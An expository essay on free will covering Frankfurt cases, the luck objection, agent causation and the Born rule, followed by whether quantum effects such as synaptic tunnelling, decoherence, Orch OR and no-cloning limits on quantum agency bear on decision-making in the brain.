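- If the blush guarantees the decision, then earlier conditions determine what Jones decides. An incompatibilist has no reason to agree that he is responsible, and Frankfurt cannot assume it without begging the question.
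- If the blush does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide against shooting after he has blushed, while Black sits back reassured. In that case he could have done otherwise.

Fischer accepts the version in which the blush guarantees the decision, but he does not assume that Jones is responsible. He argues only that if Jones is not responsible, this is not because Black made the shooting unavoidable. The incompatibilist can accept this and still think that whatever determined the decision excuses Jones.

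Derk Pereboom tried to avoid the dilemma by changing the sign that triggers the intervention. In his example, Joe is tempted to claim a tax deduction he knows is illegal. Given his psychology, he could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after paying more attention to those reasons than he has so far. He can pay that much attention at any time, but doing so would not guarantee that he decides to be honest. A neuroscientist has secretly put a device in his brain that would make him cheat as soon as he became that attentive. Joe never becomes that attentive, and he cheats on his own. Nothing determines his decision in advance, yet he could not have decided to pay what he owed.

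Joe still had an alternative, because he could have thought harder about the moral reasons. Pereboom thinks this does not explain why Joe is to blame, since he had no idea that thinking harder would trigger the device and so relieve him of responsibility for cheating. Critics reply that Joe should have thought harder anyway, and that we may be blaming him for failing to do so. This reply has some force, because the example works only if he was able to think harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate about such cases has no clear winner.

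Susan Wolf argues that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. Suppose a woman sees a child drowning and cares so much about the child's life that she is psychologically unable to walk away. Wolf sees no reason to deny her praise, since the ability to act badly would not make her freer. But if a man were psychologically unable to see or act on the reasons for helping, it would be unreasonable to blame him for walking away. On this view, Frankfurt is right about good actions, but the Consequence Argument still matters for bad ones. Wolf, like List, answers that argument by denying that physical determinism would make people's psychology deterministic.

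Even if Frankfurt's examples succeed, determinism might rule out responsibility in another way. According to Campbell and colleagues, the examples led many philosophers to look for free will in the source of an action instead of in alternatives to it. Pereboom, one of these philosophers, thinks Joe can be to blame even though he couldn't have decided otherwise, but that Professor Plum, whose decision was determined, is not to blame.

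## Whether chance gives an agent more control

Nothing determined Joe the tax cheat's decision in advance, unlike Professor Plum's. Incompatibilists think this difference matters, but it is hard to say what Joe gains from it. If he could have decided differently while being the same in every respect until that moment, it may be only luck that he decided as he did.

### The luck objection

Suppose Alice has to answer an awkward question, and nothing yet determines whether she will lie. She tells the truth. Since her decision was undetermined, there is a possible world exactly like the actual one up to that moment in which she lies. In both worlds she has the same character and reasons, and she has thought about those reasons equally carefully. Nothing about her before the decision, and nothing else, explains why she told the truth rather than lied. According to the luck objection, the difference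 is therefore just a matter of luck, and Alice is not responsible for it.

A simple answer is that Alice's reasons explain whatever she does. Her wish to be honest made her more likely to tell the truth, and it caused her to do so. If she had lied, her fear of embarrassment would have explained the lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this answer, and Christopher Franklin has developed it in detail.

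This does explain why Alice told the truth. But she had both motives in both worlds, and they were equally strong in each, so neither explains why she acted on one rather than the other. A libertarian can reply that responsibility doesn't require that kind of explanation. Smoking can explain why a man got lung cancer even if his twin smoked just as much and stayed healthy. But the man didn't control whether he got cancer, and Alice is supposed to control what she does.

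### Replaying the decision

Peter van Inwagen illustrates the objection by imagining that God repeatedly returns the universe to its state one minute before Alice's decision and lets it run again. In his figures, quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism*, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, counting the original decision. After a thousand, the totals are 493 and 508. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching would become convinced that the next result was a matter of chance. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame discuss the moment before replay number 5,087. Nothing seems special about that replay or about the original decision, so the original seems to have been a matter of chance too.

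Pruss (2022) points out that, across the replays, the proportion of truthful answers could settle between 0 and 1, Alice could do the same thing every time, or the proportion could keep changing without ever settling. Van Inwagen expects the first result because he assumes that each replay has the same probability of a truthful answer. But the other results would not look much more like control. If Alice always told the truth, we might suspect that something determined her to, and a proportion that never settled would seem even more erratic than a stable one. So the stable proportion is not itself evidence that Alice lacks control. The replays mainly illustrate that nothing before the decision varies with its result, which was already part of the luck objection.

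Laura Ekstrom objects that van Inwagen uses "chance" in two senses. An event may be a matter of chance because its probability was less than 1, or because it happened without any purpose. Undetermined decisions are a matter of chance in the first sense, but only the second clearly rules out free will. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, tries to restore van Inwagen's argument without using the word "chance".

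In his story, Clara can accept a bet by turning a key on a machine called the Randomizer. A quantum process then lights either a red lamp, meaning she doubles her money, or a white one, meaning she loses it. Once she has turned the key, nobody thinks it is up to her which lamp lights. A month earlier, scientists secretly put a smaller randomizer in her head that works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals in her brain just before she decides, making her equally likely to accept or refuse. When it fails, she decides by herself, but by coincidence she is still equally likely to do either.

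Shabo argues that Clara's randomized choice is no more up to her than the colour of the lamp, and that her unaided choice is no more up to her than the randomized one. She bases her unaided choice on reasons, but she has reasons both for accepting the bet and for refusing it, and acting on one set does not make it up to her which set she acts on. Shabo does not claim to have proved that undetermined choices can never be free. He asks libertarians to say what, beyond her having reasons, gives Clara power over the result when the device fails.

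Van Inwagen still believes in free will. He thinks it is incompatible with determinism and cannot see how it could be compatible with indeterminism, so he calls it a mystery.

### Succeeding at what one tries to do

Robert Kane answers that an undetermined result can be an achievement. Suppose a man swings his arm at a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it, and it is undetermined whether he will succeed. If the glass breaks, he is to blame even though it might not have broken. Kane's first account of moral conflict included only an effort to resist temptation, so a person who gave in had not succeeded at anything she was trying to do. In 1999 he therefore added a simultaneous effort to make the opposite choice. In his example, a businesswoman facing such a conflict is trying to make both choices, so whichever she makes, one of her efforts has succeeded.

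Even if the businesswoman's efforts are free, which is in doubt, her case differs from the tabletop case. The man was trying only to break the glass. If he had been trying equally hard to keep it whole, his success at one effort would not show that he controlled which one succeeded.

Kane also used to argue that efforts of will are indeterminate, like the position of an electron, so no one could make *exactly* the same effort in two possible worlds. Ishtiyaque Haji and Alfred Mele replied that the luck objection works just as well with efforts that are as similar as they can be.

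Kane's 2021 theory gives a better answer. If John, the would-be thief, tries to choose theft and fails, he is still undecided. The same deliberation therefore can't lead directly to theft in one world and to honesty in another, as the luck objection assumes it can. But the objection is easy to restate. Suppose that in one world John's effort succeeds at noon and he takes the money, while in another it fails and by evening he has decided against the theft. John was the same in both worlds until noon, so nothing about him explains why he became a thief in only one.

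Kane accepts that "a residual arbitrariness" remains, but he does not see it as a defect. He compares John to a novelist who has not developed her heroine's character enough to know what the heroine will do in a crisis. The novelist decides, and the decision fits the heroine's past without following from it. According to Kane, people who form their own characters are both the novelist and the heroine. They have good enough reasons for either choice, and they take responsibility for the one they make. This is an attractive account of what it is like to make a hard decision, but a novelist can rely on her own tastes and plans when the heroine's past does not settle the matter, while John has only the character that left his choice open.

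### Small beginnings and torn decisions

Mele, who has done much to develop the luck objection, also offers libertarians a reply. A person's past decisions affect how likely she is to act well now. If Alice has often lied when it suited her, she may be partly responsible for the fact that she is now as likely to lie as to tell the truth. No earlier decisions could have affected the probabilities of her first free ones, but she made those as a small child, when she was responsible for very little. Mele imagines a boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy, although until that moment there was a chance he would. It seems harsh to give him no credit.

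Perhaps the boy deserves a little, but the example makes luck seem harmless by lowering the stakes. If luck removes responsibility altogether, the boy has none, and adding up many such choices still gives none. Mele's account of how responsibility grows over a lifetime therefore depends on the judgement that the boy deserves a little, which a convinced sceptic will not share.

Mark Balaguer thinks the objection asks for more control than anyone could have. He describes Ralph, who can't decide whether to stay in Mayberry or move to New York. Ralph would like to play for the Giants and star on Broadway, but also to marry Robbi Anna and manage a local restaurant. His reasons are equally strong on both sides, and he just decides to go. Balaguer accepts that in a hundred replays Ralph would choose each option about fifty times. But each time Ralph himself chooses, consciously and on purpose, and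 nothing outside his own conscious reasons and thought influences him. Balaguer thinks this is as much control as anyone could want when their reasons are tied.

Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, replies that Ralph disappears just when he is needed to settle the decision. In an event-causal theory, only events cause decisions. Ralph's desire to be on Broadway and his belief that New York is the place for it could cause him to decide to leave. His desire to marry Robbi Anna, with a matching belief, could equally well cause him to decide to stay. These events do not settle which decision occurs, and the theory contains nothing else that could. By *settling*, Pereboom means making the difference to which action occurs and determining it, though not necessarily by causing it.

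Randolph Clarke suggests that Ralph settles the matter simply by making the decision. Libertarians should not expect anything earlier to have settled it, since they think it was open until then. Pereboom answers that when the decision occurs, it becomes true that Ralph decided to leave. But the decision did not cause itself to occur, he says, and event-causal libertarians think control is a kind of causing. Clarke is right that demanding an earlier cause that guaranteed the result would be unfair. Still, Balaguer's reply shows only that the decision is Ralph's own, not that he controls which decision he makes.

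### The agent as the one who settles it

Pereboom thinks theories of agent causation avoid this problem because they add a cause that is not an event. If Ralph himself causes his decision to leave, he settles it. Noncausal theories also avoid the problem, since they do not treat control as a kind of causation.

Van Inwagen is not persuaded that agent causation removes the luck. If Alice is an agent-cause, God can still replay her decision. In about half the replays she causes a decision to tell the truth, and in the others she causes a decision to lie. Nothing before the decision explains why she caused one and not the other, so it still seems to be a matter of luck which decision she causes.

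According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent-causal theorist can reply that this difference is not *just* luck. If causing a decision is how a person exercises free will, the two worlds differ because Alice exercises her free will differently in them. The reply is consistent, and it explains why the replays would look the same to a spectator whether or not Alice had control. But it assumes that causing a decision counts as control even when nothing determines that the agent will cause it, which van Inwagen doubts, and the theory doesn't explain how that control works.

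### Seven hundred choices in a thousand

Unlike Balaguer's account of Ralph, agent causation adds a cause to those that physicists study. Suppose that a decision to tell the truth requires a certain event in the brain, that quantum mechanics gives this event a probability of 0.7, and that it gives the event needed for a lie a probability of 0.3. Suppose also that the agent, by choosing, settles which event occurs. In 1,000 cases like this, the Born rule predicts about 700 truthful decisions. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that figure, is

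√(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 14.5.

About 95 percent of such series would contain between 672 and 728 truthful decisions. A series with 800 would be almost seven standard deviations above the mean.

If agents are free to depart from the Born rule's probabilities, it is strange that they never do. Pereboom calls this a wild coincidence. It is as if a thousand shoppers chose freely but always bought tea and coffee in proportions that a physicist had worked out from the shelves. But if agents' choices do depart from these probabilities, the Born rule is false in human brains, and physicists have no evidence that it is. The problem is worse in a deterministic theory such as de Broglie–Bohm, because a single departure would break a law.

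A thought experiment on the philosopher Philip Goff's blog makes a similar point with a million duplicates of one person, who each decide whether to water a plant. Physics predicts that roughly the same proportion will water it in every run, but if the decision were entirely up to each duplicate, the proportion should be unpredictable. One reader replied that the word "roughly" leaves all the flexibility free will needs, but it leaves very little. If the probability of watering is 0.7, the standard deviation for a million decisions is about 458, or less than 0.05 percent of the total.

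Clarke replies that agents are not free to depart from these probabilities and do not need to be. In Clarke's theory, Leo and his reasons always cause a decision together, so the probability of 0.7 is the probability that they will jointly produce a truthful decision. This requires no coincidence because they are not two independent processes. Clarke discusses the subject in "Are We Free to Obey the Laws?" (2010).

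Timothy O'Connor removes the coincidence in a different way. He thinks that a person's power to cause her own decisions emerges from the organization of her brain, and that her reasons incline this power toward some decisions more than others. Alice may be more strongly inclined to cause an honest decision than a dishonest one, but only she causes whichever decision she makes. If the same brain states produce both her inclinations and the physical probabilities, we should expect the two to match.

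Both replies answer the charge of coincidence, but they strengthen the luck objection. If there is a fixed probability of 0.7 that Leo will cause a truthful decision, he will decide to tell the truth in about 70 percent of many replays, and he can no more change that long-run frequency than an atom can change its half-life. Clarke and O'Connor can say that Leo controls each choice but not the average, which may be true, though no statistics could show it.

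*Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (2023) argues that Pereboom's conclusion holds for deterministic laws but fails for statistical ones. Statistical laws do differ, because no finite series of choices strictly contradicts a law of chance. Even 1,000 truthful decisions out of 1,000 are possible, with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁵. But Pereboom's argument is about what is credible rather than what is strictly possible, so the problem remains for agents whose choices are independent of the physical probabilities.

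No two decisions are really alike, but this variation doesn't free an agent from statistics if a physical law fixes the probability on each occasion. A person's brain changes with everything she does, so the probability that she tells the truth might be 0.7 today and 0.5 tomorrow. Physicists can add up different probabilities as easily as equal ones. If 500 decisions have a probability of 0.7 and 500 have a probability of 0.5, physicists will expect about 600 truthful decisions, with a standard deviation of about 15.

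### Choices that change the odds

Some authors accept that free choices would violate the Born rule. Henry Stapp, for example, proposed in 2015 that the mind biases quantum outcomes. Mandayam Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth (2012), in *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, give a formula for the violation. They argue that libertarian free will must interfere with physics whether or not the laws are deterministic, because fixed probabilities constrain an agent's choices in the long run, just as a deterministic law constrains each choice. Quantum mechanics only makes the interference less drastic, since departing from its probabilities is a smaller violation than breaking a deterministic law.

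In their model, a person's nature, including her desires and drives, gives each option a physical probability *p*. Her understanding recommends the options with different weights, *u*. Her freedom of will is a number *σ* between 0 and 1, which measures how far she can move the probability from the first figure towards the second:

*p*′ = *σu* + (1 − *σ*)*p*.

For example, suppose a man's nature gives coffee and tea a probability of one quarter each and alcohol a probability of one half. For the sake of his health, his understanding gives coffee and tea one half each and alcohol zero. If *σ* is 0.5, the probability that he chooses alcohol falls from one half to one quarter.

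The formula also shows how large a violation might be. Suppose Leo's understanding recommends the option with a physical probability of 0.3. If *σ* is only 0.1, the probability of the other option falls from 0.7 to 0.63, so he would choose it about 630 times in 1,000 instead of 700. This is nearly five standard deviations below the Born-rule figure. An experimenter would notice the difference by preparing the same brain state 1,000 times, but nobody can do that. Mandayam Nayakar and colleagues expect the deviations to occur in tiny regions inside brain cells, where noise and measurement errors would hide them. They admit that such deviations could also violate conservation of energy and allow signals faster than light.

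These are serious drawbacks for a theory whose main evidence would be so hard to find. The model also brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because unless *σ* is 1, the person's choice is still random, only with better odds. The model does not explain why one person has a higher *σ* than another. Mandayam Nayakar and colleagues concede that without such an explanation, we can judge someone's responsibility only relative to the amount of freedom she happens to have.

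### Openness, unpredictability and control

The model is more useful for separating control from unpredictability. It compares three people who face a choice between good and evil and all understand that they should choose good. The criminals' natures incline them entirely towards evil, and the table assumes the same of the saint:

| Person | *σ* | Probability of choosing good | Unpredictability |
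|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Conscientious criminal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Hardened criminal | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

A saint and a hardened criminal are equally predictable, but only the saint does what she thinks is right. A conscientious criminal is the hardest of the three to predict because he has only partial control. Danko Georgiev's measure of free will in bits would rank the conscientious criminal above the saint. Georgiev accepts that a person exercises less free will as she learns which option brings a reward and her choices become more certain.

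An open future, meaning one with more than one possible path, is different from both unpredictability and control. A billiard ball on a table with a round obstacle soon becomes unpredictable even though only one path is open to it. A radioactive atom has an open future if its decay is a matter of chance, but it has no control over that future. Pereboom thinks even a person whose actions are determined can settle what she does, since she would often have acted differently if her reasons had been different. On this view, control does not require an open future.

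Libertarians have to explain what indeterminism adds to an agent's control. Suppose two women both judge that they ought to tell the truth. The first woman's judgement determines that she will decide to do so, while the second woman's makes that decision 70 percent likely. Franklin and Ekstrom say that the second woman has an opportunity to do otherwise, which increases her control, and Kane says that she has *dual* control because she can exercise it in either of two ways. If incompatibilism is true, the first woman lacks an opportunity that the second has. But the second woman has a 30 percent chance of doing what she thinks she should not, and if she does, her judgement will have failed to guide her.

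This drawback does not arise in a torn decision like Ralph's, because he has no settled judgement for chance to override. Chance leaves both options open to him but does not help him choose between them.

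## Whether quantum events affect decisions in the brain

Quantum events happen in Ralph's brain, as they do in all matter, but most have no effect on anything larger. For chance to leave his decision open, a quantum event would have to change what some neuron does, and that change would have to spread to many thousands of other neurons before he decides. The event would also have to be truly random, which no event is in the de Broglie–Bohm theory.

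Quantum physics could affect a person's decision through *amplification* or *coherence*. In amplification, a random quantum event turns out one way or the other almost instantly, and ordinary brain activity magnifies the result. In coherence, part of the brain stays in a superposition long enough for the alternatives to interfere while the person is thinking. Kane's theory needs only amplification, but theories that treat the brain as a quantum computer need coherence, which is much harder to achieve in warm, wet tissue.

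### A quantum trigger at the synapse

The physicist Friedrich Beck and the neuroscientist John Eccles published the most concrete model of amplification in 1992. A synapse does not always release a packet of chemical messenger when a nerve impulse reaches it. Beck and Eccles proposed that the impulse puts a grid of molecules inside the cell membrane into an unstable state. A *quasiparticle*, a collective motion that behaves like a single particle, may then tunnel through an energy barrier that it could not cross in classical physics. If it does, the synapse releases the packet. The trigger could be an electron moving from one molecule to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model gives release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with observation.

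Heat also makes molecules move at random, and a quantum trigger has to stand out against this noise. The uncertainty principle implies that a particle of mass *m* confined to a region of width *L* has an energy of roughly

*E* = *h*²/(2*mL*²),

where *h* is Planck's constant. At room temperature, quantum processes stand out from thermal ones only above about 0.01 electronvolts. The formula gives these energies for a region 3 nanometres wide, a typical size for the molecular machinery of a synapse:

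| Particle | Approximate energy (electronvolts) |
|---|---|
| Electron | 0.17 |
| Quasiparticle with ten times the electron's mass | 0.017 |
| Proton | 0.00009 |
| Calcium ion | 0.000002 |

An electron therefore passes the test easily, while a calcium ion fails by a factor of several thousand. This is a problem for Stapp's theory, which relies on the uncertainty of calcium ions. Smith (2008), in *Synapses, Quantum Theory and Panpsychism*, cites Stapp's own estimate that the uncertainty in an ion's sideways speed is only about 1 percent of its forward speed. Release also requires four or five calcium ions to bind to each of about fifteen sensor molecules, so a small change in the path of one ion would rarely matter. Smith also objects that the channel opens to more than 2 nanometres at its base, but this is less convincing because the related potassium channel Smith describes is only about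 0.3 nanometres wide at its narrowest point.

Smith is also sceptical of Beck and Eccles, because later research showed that neurotransmitter release is far more complex than they imagined. A 2018 abstract, *The quantum physics of synaptic communication via the SNARE protein complex*, still describes their quasiparticles as "unidentified". The review *Quantum biology* is more favourable, and reports that tunnelling can affect neurotransmitter release. But tunnelling might speed up a chemical reaction on average without any single tunnelling event determining whether a synapse releases its packet.

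Even if single quantum events decide whether a synapse releases neurotransmitter, a choice depends on many synapses. Suppose 10,000 synapses each have a 35 percent chance of release. On average 3,500 will release, with a standard deviation of about 48, so independent random events mostly cancel out. The physicist Klaus Hepp objected that they would produce only a noisy network. Beck suggested that noise might help weak signals cross a threshold and so create ordered patterns, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the problem as unsolved. Kane can reply that a few events might still decide the outcome when someone is torn between two options.

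If the brain is that sensitive, however, thermal noise could also tip the balance. The outcome could still be undetermined, because collisions between molecules magnify small uncertainties, as on the billiard table with the round obstacle. If quantum events are truly random, some of that randomness would probably reach neurons this way, without any special trigger. Kane would then have indeterminism in the brain, but it would be present all the time, and he needs it to increase when people are torn between choices. Whether it would give them any control is a separate question.

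Eccles wanted more than chance to govern neurotransmitter release, so he and Beck proposed that a mental intention briefly raises its probability, but they did not explain how. If the intention is not physical, this violates causal closure. Smith asks how the will would find the right synapses among more than a hundred billion, no two of which are identical.

### How long a superposition lasts

Coherence faces a different obstacle, because decoherence would destroy any superposition of a neuron firing and resting. About a million sodium ions rush in through a neuron's membrane when it fires, so in such a superposition each of these ions would be in two places about 10 nanometres apart. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long the superposition would last.

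A water molecule that bounces off an ion moves away differently depending on where the ion was. It therefore carries off information about the ion's position, and the two alternatives can no longer interfere. A single collision with any one of the million ions is enough. If each ion has *Λ* collisions per second and there are *N* ions, the superposition lasts about

*τ* = 1/(*NΛ*).

Collisions with water molecules or other ions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and the electrical influence of nearby ions would do so in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least 10¹⁶ times longer. Tegmark accepts that his estimates could be wrong by a few powers of ten, but this would not change the conclusion. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

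Tegmark also argues that a better-protected quantum process elsewhere in the brain would not help, because it would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons. This argument is less conclusive, because a quantum computer also loses its superposition when someone reads the result, but by then it has finished the calculation.

Rapid decoherence does not rule out amplification, since a quantum event can have a random result even if its alternatives never interfere again. It also does not directly refute Stapp's Zeno proposal. In a reply with the same title as Tegmark's article, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, Stapp says his theory relies on decoherence and does not need the brain to be a quantum computer.

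### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The best-known theory that needs quantum coherence is *orchestrated objective reduction*, or Orch OR, by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. Penrose starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He argues that mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed procedure could establish, so some process in the brain must be non-computable, meaning that no computer program could reproduce it. He thinks this process is the collapse of the quantum state.

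In Penrose's view, gravity causes the collapse. Mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places is also in a superposition of two curvatures. Penrose thinks such a superposition is unstable and lasts about

*τ* = *ħ*/*E*,

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. More mass in superposition means a larger *E* and a faster collapse.

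Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, which are made of the protein tubulin. According to the theory, tubulin molecules can be in superpositions of different shapes. These superpositions extend across many neurons and perform quantum computations, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience. The theory calls the collapse "orchestrated" because processes in the microtubules shape the superposition beforehand. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński estimate that a superposition of a billion tubulin molecules in about a thousand neurons would collapse after half a second. Since *E* grows with the number of molecules, a superposition of ten billion would collapse after about a twentieth of a second.

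Hameroff claims that Orch OR can rescue conscious free will. In his account, each collapse selects states of tubulin that affect how neurons fire, so the conscious event has physical effects. He thinks people are not just machines carrying out an algorithm, because this selection is non-computable. He also suggests that quantum effects could act backwards in time, which would help explain how consciousness could cause an action even when experiments seem to show that it comes too late.

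But a non-computable process, like an unpredictable one, can still be deterministic, and in that case the past and the laws of physics would determine Ralph's decision. If the collapse is partly random instead, the luck objection applies again. Orch OR might explain how conscious events have effects, but non-computability by itself does not make the decision up to Ralph.

### The dispute over microtubules

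Tegmark also estimated that a superposition in a microtubule could last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. He considered a disturbance called a kink, which travels along the tube and might be in a superposition of two positions. Hagan and colleagues reply that Orch OR instead requires only a superposition of different shapes of tubulin, in which atomic nuclei shift by about their own width. They also replace the kink's electric charge with the weaker effect of tubulin's uneven distribution of charge, and account for the surrounding water, which reduces electrical forces. They estimate 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

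Most of this difference comes from the distance assumed between the two positions. In Tegmark's formula, the decoherence time is inversely proportional to that distance. Hagan and colleagues make the distance about ten million times smaller, which explains roughly seven of the eight or nine powers of ten by which they lengthen his estimate. But a shift that small, about the width of an atomic nucleus, would hardly change a protein's shape, because chemical bonds are tens of thousands of times longer. It is hard to see how the two positions could then affect a neuron differently. If they differed enough to matter, they would probably decohere much faster.

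Coherence would need further protection to reach the timescale of thought. Hagan and colleagues suggest that a gel of the protein actin surrounds the microtubules during the quantum computation, then turns liquid so that information can pass in and out. The gel and the ordered water around it would keep disturbances away and extend coherence to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. They also think energy from the cell's metabolism could maintain coherence, much as a power supply keeps a laser working at room temperature.

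| Superposition | Estimated duration (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Neuron firing and resting (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Kink in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Shapes of tubulin (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with actin gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| *Brain activity relevant to thought, for comparison* | *10⁻³ to 10⁻¹* |

Hagan and colleagues fairly object that Tegmark's formula implies superpositions disappear faster as the temperature falls. In quantum devices, superpositions last longer at lower temperatures. The formula could still be roughly right at body temperature, but its failure in the cold is a reason to check its assumptions.

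Other researchers are divided. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they do not think Tegmark has ruled out every quantum model of the brain. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) reports objections to the way tubulin is supposed to switch between shapes. Defenders answer some of the criticism by suggesting that quantum effects may occur only in microtubules with a suitable geometry.

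*On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) argues that microtubules could work as quantum computers at body temperature if a proposed mechanism exists in nature. It accepts that coherence lasting a few hundred femtoseconds, close to Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻¹³ seconds, would be too short. It attributes decoherence to the microtubule's ordinary surroundings, not to gravity, so even if the proposal is correct, it would not confirm Penrose's account of collapse.

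### What experiments have found

In 2013, Anirban Bandyopadhyay's laboratory in Japan reported that microtubules vibrate and conduct electricity in ways expected of large quantum systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a later analysis by Matti Pitkänen, who doubted that these results were enough to confirm Orch OR.

In 2024, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College tested whether microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. The group injected male rats with either epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, or a drug-free liquid. It then gave the rats 4 percent isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and measured how long they took to lose the reflex of turning themselves upright. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. This suggests that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. The result is weak evidence for quantum consciousness,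 though, because microtubules also transport materials inside neurons, and epothilone B might affect anaesthesia through a classical process.

Also in 2024, Philip Kurian's group at Howard University studied tryptophan, an amino acid found in tubulin and many other proteins. When ultraviolet light excites a large network of tryptophan molecules, they can share the excitation and emit light faster together than they would separately, which is called superradiance. The group calculated that superradiance could involve more than 100,000 tryptophan molecules in microtubules, and its fluorescence measurements agreed with the predicted increase in light. A collective quantum effect can therefore survive in warm, disordered proteins, but the experiment did not show that the effect lasts as long as a thought or influences whether a neuron fires.

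Physicists have tested the idea of gravitational collapse more directly. In the simplest mathematical version, the Diósi–Penrose model, collapse gives particles small random jolts, which should make charged particles emit faint radiation. A team at the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy looked for this radiation with a germanium detector, shielded from cosmic rays by the mountain above. They found so little, in results published in 2020, that the model could only be correct if each nucleus were spread over at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The actual spread in the crystal is about ten times smaller, so the results rule out the version of the model without adjustable parameters. Penrose could still be right if gravity causes collapse without the jolts, but Orch OR would then need a different account of how collapse happens.

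The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed another way to protect coherence. He thinks the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms inside small clusters of calcium phosphate could stay entangled for hours or days. If these clusters entered several neurons, they could coordinate the release of chemical messengers, which would answer Hepp's worry about uncorrelated noise. One test is to replace calcium with different isotopes of lithium, whose nuclear spins differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports supporting evidence from animals. But the isotopes also differ in mass, so a difference in behaviour would not by itself show that entanglement caused it.

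### Why an agent needs to copy information

Even perfect coherence might not give a brain what it needs to make decisions. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, consider a system that follows the Schrödinger equation without decoherence or collapse. They ask whether it could meet three conditions for agency:

1. It can build a world-model, an internal representation of its surroundings and its own place in them.
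2. It can use the model to work out the likely consequences of alternative actions.
3. It can reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities.

For example, a woman is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when there is an 80 percent chance of rain. She values the exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it does not. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. To compare the options, she has to use the same information about the weather and the bus more than once. In effect, she makes a copy of her world-model for each action.

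This is easy with classical information, but she could not perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, because of the *no-cloning theorem* on which D'Ariano and Faggin also rely. Suppose a machine correctly copies an electron that is on the left and an electron that is on the right. Quantum evolution is *linear*, which means that the machine acts on each part of a superposition separately and the results add up. If the electron has amplitudes of 0.6 for left (L) and 0.8 for right (R), the machine produces

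0.6|LL⟩ + 0.8|RR⟩.

Two separate copies of the original would instead be in the state

0.36|LL⟩ + 0.48|LR⟩ + 0.48|RL⟩ + 0.64|RR⟩.

The machine has linked the two electrons so that they are always found on the same side, which is different from copying the first one.

The no-cloning theorem prevents a purely quantum agent from building a world-model by copying unknown states around it. The agent could move a state into its own memory, but the model would then describe something no longer in the environment. Deliberation is also a problem, because simulating one action uses up the agent's only copy of the state. The agent could undo the simulation and try another action, but this would erase the first result.

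Adlam and colleagues then suppose the environment happens to contain any number of identical copies. The agent can now meet the first two conditions, but linearity still prevents it from reliably choosing the best action. For example, the agent might want an electron to be on the left, and be able either to leave it alone or to swap left and right. The agent would try each action on a separate copy, then apply whichever worked better to a third.

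This works perfectly if every electron is definitely on the left or definitely on the right. If each instead has a 75 percent chance of being found on the left, leaving the third electron alone is clearly better. But the tests produce a superposition of verdicts, and the agent takes a different action in each part of it. In the circuit that Adlam and colleagues describe, this lowers the chance of finding the third electron on the left to 62.5 percent, so the agent would have done better not to deliberate. They also prove that no quantum operation of this kind can select the better action for every possible state.

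Imperfect copies do not solve the problem. Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its *fidelity*, the probability that it passes a test for being the original state. If an agent turns one unknown state of a two-state system into *M* equally good copies, the best possible fidelity of each is

*F* = (2*M* + 1)/(3*M*).

| Number of copies | Best fidelity of each |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5/6, or about 0.83 |
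| 3 | 7/9, or about 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 2/3, or about 0.67 |
| *Random state, for comparison* | *1/2 on average* |

The more options the agent considers, the worse its copies become. Adlam and colleagues also tested four decision circuits on 26 states, and the average fidelity of the result to the agent's goal was around 2/3. With perfect copies, a circuit that compared two actions did no better on average than a circuit that tested only one. They leave open whether someone could design a better circuit.

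An important exception is an agent that knows in advance that its surroundings will always be in one of a set of perfectly distinguishable states, such as definitely left or definitely right. It can copy these states without error and choose the best action every time. Decoherence creates roughly this situation in everyday life because it quickly destroys superpositions of large objects in different places. Decoherence therefore makes ordinary agency possible, even though it also makes quantum computation in the brain difficult. For the same reason, the result does not count against people having agency in the many-worlds theory, even though the wave function never collapses there.

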